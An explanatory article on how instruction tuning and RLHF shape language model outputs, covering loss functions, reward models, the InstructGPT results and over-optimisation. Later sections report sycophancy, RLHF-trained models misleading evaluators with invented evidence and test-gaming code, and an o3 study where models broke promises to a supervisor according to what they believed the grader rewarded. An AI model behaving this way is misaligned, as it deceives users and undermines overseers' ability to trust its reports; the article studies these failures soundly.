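# How instruction tuning and RLHF make a language model prefer good answers, and the limits of the effect

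## What a language model learns from text, and how it is then tuned

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers build the model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, most of it from the web. Post-training is everything after that, and is meant to make the model behave as an assistant. Its two best-known methods are instruction tuning, which trains the model on example instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. A base model has had only pretraining, while a tuned model has also had instruction tuning, RLHF or both.

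A base model tends to match the quality of the writing it is given to continue. Tuning shifts its output toward helpful answers. How far the output shifts, and how much the pretraining data still influences it, depends on what each stage of training optimises.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers. The training text comes mostly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages, to which developers add code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias. Companies seldom publish the exact mixture, but the mixture is public for Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens from the research institute AI2. Common Crawl makes up 85.3% of Dolma, according to Barolo.

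During pretraining the model reads a document $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_T$ and at each position assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Averaged over the whole corpus, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often tokens follow one another in it. The formula has no term for whether the text is true or well written, so each token in a careless forum post counts as much as one in an edited encyclopedia article.

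Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible continuations of a prompt. Each reply a user sees is usually one draw from this distribution. So a model "prefers" good answers to the extent that it assigns them a high total probability.

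A base model that has learned its corpus well spreads its probability over the possible continuations of a prompt, roughly in proportion to how often each would follow such a line. If the prompt is only "What is the capital of France?", the next word might be "Paris", as on a trivia page with answers, or "Marseille", as in a joke thread or a post by someone who has it wrong. The next line might also be another question, as on a pupil's worksheet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example that a base model might respond by asking for the capital of Germany and then the capital of Italy.

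Good and bad answers still differ in probability. People write "Paris" after that question far more often than "Marseille", so the model gives "Paris" more probability. Because this depends on how common an answer is, the model favours the wrong answer on subjects where most writers are mistaken.

Real samples show all three behaviours. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the tuned model InstructGPT, includes several from the base model GPT-3. Asked what a certain list does in a piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, as in an exam paper, though it answered the question in about half of the samples drawn. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, it replied that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Given a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog,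 it wrote three more story requests. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviours and did not first put GPT-3 into a question-answering mode, so the samples don't show how often it fails in general.

A much stronger base model behaves similarly. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

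### What "high-quality" can mean

An answer can be good in several senses, and it can easily be good in one but not another. It is correct if what it states is true. It is helpful if it does what the user wanted, so a long, accurate history of Paris is a poor reply to someone who asked for the name of France's capital. It is clear if a reader can follow it easily, and safe if it does not lead to harm. It is preferred if a rater likes it better than the alternative.

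An answer can be clearly written and still be wrong, as one InstructGPT sample shows. The prompt was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The reply is fluent and polite, but it is based on the question's false premise and cites invented experts. It claims that "some experts" think eating socks helps the brain out of its altered state, though it adds that no hard evidence supports the theories.

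Ouyang and colleagues measured the senses of "good" separately. Their main measure was which answer their paid labelers preferred. For truthfulness, they counted invented details in tasks that supplied the source text, and they tested the model on a set of questions called TruthfulQA. For harm, they dropped a general "potentially harmful" rating because it took too much speculation about how people would use the output. They relied instead on narrower signs, such as whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. When the criteria conflicted, the labelers put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

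Preference is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to seem better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. For some prompts, correctness doesn't apply, as in his example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Because RLHF uses only the raters' choices, truth and safety affect the training only as far as raters notice and reward them.

### Instruction tuning

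Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starts from the base model and a collection of prompts $x$ with good answers $y$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the collection and $T$ is now the length of the answer. This is the pretraining loss again. What differs is the data, and the fact that the sum normally runs over the tokens of the answer only, so that the model learns to produce replies and gets no training in writing users' questions.

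Much of the model's shift toward answering comes from the format of the tuning examples. Developers wrap every example in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks which text comes from the user and where the assistant's reply begins. When someone uses the model, the software ends the prompt with the marker that opens the reply. In the tuning data, an answer always followed that marker, and a worksheet of further questions almost never did. In a small exercise from Lambert, a base model with about a billion parameters first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers concisely and stops.

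Instruction tuning makes small updates to the model. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the learning rate (which sets the size of each update) peaked at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ in pretraining and at $1 \times 10^{-5}$ in instruction tuning, thirty times lower.

Instruction tuning, like pretraining, trains the model to imitate text, but the text is better chosen. It raises the probability of the demonstrated answers, including any flaws in them, and the loss includes no examples of answers to avoid.

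### The reward model

Unlike a demonstration, a comparison of two answers gives information about a bad answer as well as a good one. Telling the two apart is also much easier than writing a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

A reward model turns these choices into a score. Developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, for a prompt and an answer, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's own parameters. To fit it they assume the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a rater chooses answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

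$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\big],$$

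with $y_c$ the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

The single scale is a strong assumption. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the formula treats their disagreements as noise around one underlying ranking. If half of all raters want a brief answer and half want a thorough one, the reward model's fitted scores for the two answers come out equal and don't show that there were two groups of raters.

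### The RLHF objective

In the RLHF stage proper, the model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of poor ones. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The quantity to maximise is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

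The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, averaged over prompts like the reward, and $\beta$ sets its price. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

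It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Invented numbers for the question about France show how the terms trade off.

| Continuation | Probability before | Probability after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| More questions | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| A wrong city | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1 |

The change raises the expected reward from 0.30 to 0.85, a gain of 0.55, and the KL divergence is 0.37. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.037, far less than the gain, so the change is worth making. With $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.74, more than the gain, so leaving the model as it was is better than making this change. If "Paris" had started at a probability of one in a million, raising it to 0.90 would give a divergence of about 12. The penalty thus favours answers that the starting model already produced fairly often, and the objective's exact optimum is a reweighting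 of that model's distribution.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement. If the language model is optimised too strongly against the reward model, it learns to produce answers that score well but that people dislike, a failure known as over-optimisation. InstructGPT's RLHF started from the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty kept the trained model close to one that already answered questions, and only indirectly close to the base model.

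RLHF also differs from instruction tuning in that it scores whole answers, whereas the SFT loss is computed token by token. The model itself generates the answers that RLHF scores, including bad ones.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. It works directly on the rater's pairs. For any answer, write $h_\theta$ for the change in its log-probability since the start of training:

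$$h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss compares this change for the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(x, y_c) - h_\theta(x, y_r))\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss falls when the chosen answer's probability, relative to the starting model, rises against the rejected answer's. Because only this gap matters, the probability of both answers can drop, as long as the rejected one drops by more. Lambert notes that this can happen in practice, and that it is unclear where the lost probability goes. DPO is simple and takes little compute, and many open models have used it.

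### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 recipe had three steps: instruction tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. Developers rarely run it just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which teams update the preference data and the reward models. The larger change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

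Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, shows the transition. It used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on only about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made checked rewards central. Its developers first trained it on over 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Next they fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of them general queries, and finished with a round that mixed checked rewards with preference reward models. Even so, the reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining the underlying model (147,000 against 2.8 million). That ratio has been growing since.

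By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one model. To do this, the final model writes answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

Checked rewards also reduce the need for a KL penalty. A test that runs the code is harder to fool than a reward model, so many reasoning runs drop the penalty altogether. The starting model still matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model sometimes makes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed before instruction tuning. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat until tuning got the model to write some well-formed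 queries.

The phases can now also overlap at the end of pretraining, in a stage called "mid-training". Developers train the model on a smaller, selected body of high-quality text, which can include instructions with responses. The resulting base model has already been trained on questions and answers before tuning, so it may well answer the question about France straight away. Comparing it with its tuned version then shows only part of the effect of instruction data.

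How much human feedback contributes depends on the task. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning entirely for reasoning and agent work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a reward model would only have added noise, because every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data had an unambiguous automatic check. But no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is tactful. Lambert holds that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. Both accounts can be true if automatically checked rewards build a model's skills and preference training shapes its general behavior as an assistant.

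The feedback now often comes from other language models instead of human raters. By Lambert's figures, a human comparison costs a dollar or more in 2026, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. AI judges also grade answers against rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable solution. Nobody has published how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but pass systematic biases on to the model trained on them.

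## Human judges: how much better the answers become, and what judges reward

The most direct way to measure how far tuning shifts a model is to ask people whether they prefer its answers from before or after tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did this in 2022 for GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and people chose the tuned model's answers by a wide margin. Later experiments found that judges mostly reward better answers, but also give some credit for agreeing with the user or sounding convincing. RLHF trains on those choices too.

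### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test for spotting harmful text and for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning and ranked outputs on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most prompts came from customers who had tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked for open-ended writing, and only about a fifth were classification or question answering.

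OpenAI split the data by customer, so no customer's prompts were in both the training and test sets. On the test prompts, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (give or take 3 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large.

Both stages of tuning contributed. The final model beat the version with instruction tuning alone in about 73% of comparisons. The tuning data mattered too. OpenAI also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0, two collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%.

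Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the 40 who had. OpenAI hired this second group to check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the first. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the original labelers also predicted the choices of the remaining fifth almost as well as those of the labelers they were trained on (69.6% against 72.4%). However, the second group came from the same vendors as the first, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

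Truthfulness improved too. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, GPT-3 invented content in 41% of outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. The smallest InstructGPT was an exception. It scored slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size, even though labelers had preferred its answers to those of the largest GPT-3.

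Tuning also lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, without much changing the labelers' preferences.

### How much a prompt achieves without tuning

A base model can also answer better if the prompt shows it what kind of text to continue. For a fairer comparison, OpenAI gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a prefix with examples of instructions being followed. Two researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes, and OpenAI used the one whose outputs scored highest with the reward model. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% against GPT-3 alone to 71% against GPT-3 with this prefix.

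The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts win rates into score differences, gives a rough estimate of how much the prefix helped. A win rate of 85% corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and 71% to a difference of 0.90. If the formula holds here, the prefix closed about half of the gap without changing any parameters.

So GPT-3 could already produce many of the better answers, but a bare instruction often failed to elicit them. Tuning helped partly by making answering the default, so users no longer needed the prefix. The remaining gap is harder to interpret. Tuning did something that this prefix did not, but a better prompt might have narrowed the gap, since the search for a prefix was limited to four candidates and two hours.

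The test prompts may also have favoured InstructGPT, since customers had written most of them for its early versions. OpenAI repeated the comparison using prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models and worded to suit a base model, and the results did not change significantly.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Accuracy dropped by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even if the user added "but I'm really not sure". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answers.

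To see whether human raters encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A regression estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

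In a second experiment, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

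These figures come from a stress test in which each agreeing reply was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. They show that judges can fail to penalise sycophancy, but not that RLHF creates it. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or instruction tuning must have contributed.

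Agreeing with users is also often right, since many of their claims are true. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They then checked whether raters had picked the more agreeable answer in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

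| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Overall, raters have a weak preference for agreement, and much of it appears where agreement was appropriate. But some differences between datasets are large. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference seems to depend more on who the raters are and what they are asked to do than on any general human love of flattery.

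Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two sources of sycophancy that can arise without human raters. One is the instructions given to AI judges. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against grading criteria that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than versions trained against criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked the values because they were likely to have this effect, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs. The other source is the prompt. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

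### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 sycophancy reached a widely used product. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

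The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

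The update generally did well in automatic evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good.

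This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. The company did not publish a comparison that removed one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem. The failure of the user trial is better established, because people liked the answers even though the model was worse by OpenAI's own standards.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters often don't know the right answer to hard questions, so RLHF may reward whatever looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem.

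They applied RLHF to models with about 7 billion parameters that had already had supervised training on the task. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because they had noticed that their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests.

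Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after RLHF, without being told which was which. They had 3 minutes per reading question and 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The table's "false positives" are wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF |
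|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The models had become better at defending wrong answers. The reading model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Lack of effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

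When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was mainly the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. The percentages come from small models, hard tasks and hurried judges, so they can't be applied to current assistants. Even so, they show that a higher preference score can be weak evidence of better answers. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, which would normally count as a good result for a new model, but almost none of that increase came from more correct answers.

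### A taste for familiar wording

Even between equally correct answers, raters are not neutral. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They modelled the helpfulness rating as

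$$\text{rating} = u(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \text{noise}.$$

Here $u(x, y)$ is the real usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a base model. The probability it assigns to the answer is a proxy for how typical the wording is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favor typical text even when it is no more useful. On 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

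The answers in each pair were equally correct, but they may have differed in clarity, and clear writing is probably also more typical. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for readable answers.

Whatever its source, this extra credit makes RLHF shift probability among equally useful answers toward those the base model already favoured. Suppose three jokes about coffee are equally good, and a base model produces them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the bias squares these numbers and they are then rescaled to add up to 1, the new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model now tells the first joke more than three-quarters of the time, though it is no better than the other two. This loss of variety is called mode collapse.

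Instruction tuning does not always have the same effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can make outputs more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. It also argues that the bias toward typical text does not go away as developers collect more comparisons. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of raters' preferences, which include the bias.

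### Too much optimisation against a reward model

The reward model inherits the raters' biases and adds mistakes of its own. Measuring the resulting over-optimisation with people is expensive because it takes a very large number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

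They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest with the proxy. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

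In these formulas $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy, unrelated to the earlier uses of those letters. Roughly, $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. The best stopping point is where the slope is zero, which is $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold far enough out, the gain from best-of-$n$ falls to zero when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to 60,000.

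Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. The gold standard was itself a reward model, and two reward models may share errors that people wouldn't make, in which case the experiment understates the problem.

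Methods that skip the reward model also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that win rates in DPO-style training, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem, although judges often favour long answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data, which a developer would need to decide how many labels to buy.

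A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the tuned model's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this can strengthen the reward model's errors. The tuned model's answers influence what the reward model learns, but standard RLHF treats the reward model as fixed in each round. The tuned model drifts toward poor answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers become the new training data. They derive a correction term that accounts for this influence, and report that an approximate version prevented the collapse in a model with a billion parameters. Their proof assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which isn't guaranteed for real neural networks. In their smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward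 model was too simple to represent true quality.

### Models that side with the grader

In all these cases a model can exploit a judge's weakness without representing the judge, because training strengthens whatever scored well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also come to act on what they have learned about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is hard to tell from behaviour, because pleasing the grader and doing what the developer wants usually lead to the same action.

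The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used further training to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run and made two copies of each. One copy trained on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

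A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Results were similar on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the run, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

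This run trained o3 for capability, with an automated grader and without safety training, so it isn't evidence about RLHF from human judges. It is also a single run, measured mostly on short programming tasks. But it does complicate measuring quality by testing. The late version was honest in 91% of trials under one set of documents and 13% under the other, so it would have scored well on an evaluation that happened to resemble the first condition.

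### Bad continuations that a trial does not sample

Human judges in a trial see only the answers a model produces, so the trial doesn't directly measure the probability the model still assigns to other answers. When bad answers become less common, the trial can't show whether tuning has removed them from the output distribution or only made them rarer.

InstructGPT still invented content in about a fifth of its outputs on tasks with a source text. Rarer failures are hard to detect by sampling. Suppose a tuned model gives some harmful continuation a probability of 1 in 10,000. A test with 250 answers has about a 2.5% chance of catching it, so the model will usually get the same result as one that could never produce it. Yet the continuation would appear about 100 times in a million answers to users. Even a model with no failures in 250 answers could have a failure rate of around 1%. Ouyang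 and colleagues faced this problem. Their labelers marked outputs for violent or sexual content and for harmful advice, but on ordinary customers' prompts these were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between the models.

The probabilities also depend on the prompt. OpenAI drew its main test prompts from the same source as the training prompts, though from new customers, and most were ordinary requests. Adding a prefix found in a two-hour search to GPT-3's prompts closed about half the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The preference results don't rule out a prefix that makes InstructGPT return to the base model's worse continuations.

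## What the mathematics of tuning predicts

For an idealised model, RLHF makes bad continuations rarer but does not remove them. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which is the starting model's distribution with high-scoring continuations scaled up and low-scoring ones scaled down, but never to zero. A prompt that makes good answers unlikely before tuning therefore also makes them less likely afterwards.

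### The optimum of RLHF

Let $J(\pi)$ be the RLHF objective for a single prompt $x$: the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

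The proof is short. Writing out the KL divergence and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The values in the denominator add up to $Z(x)$ instead of 1. Dividing them by $Z(x)$ turns them into $\pi^*$, so that

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

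Training can't change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when the divergence is zero and $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. In the example about the capital of France, raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.50 to 0.90 was not worth the penalty at $\beta = 2$. The formula shows that raising it to 0.66 maximizes $J$.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The starting model is the prior belief and the exponential of the reward acts as the evidence. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two continuations $a$ and $b$:

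$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x, a) - r(x, b))/\beta}.$$

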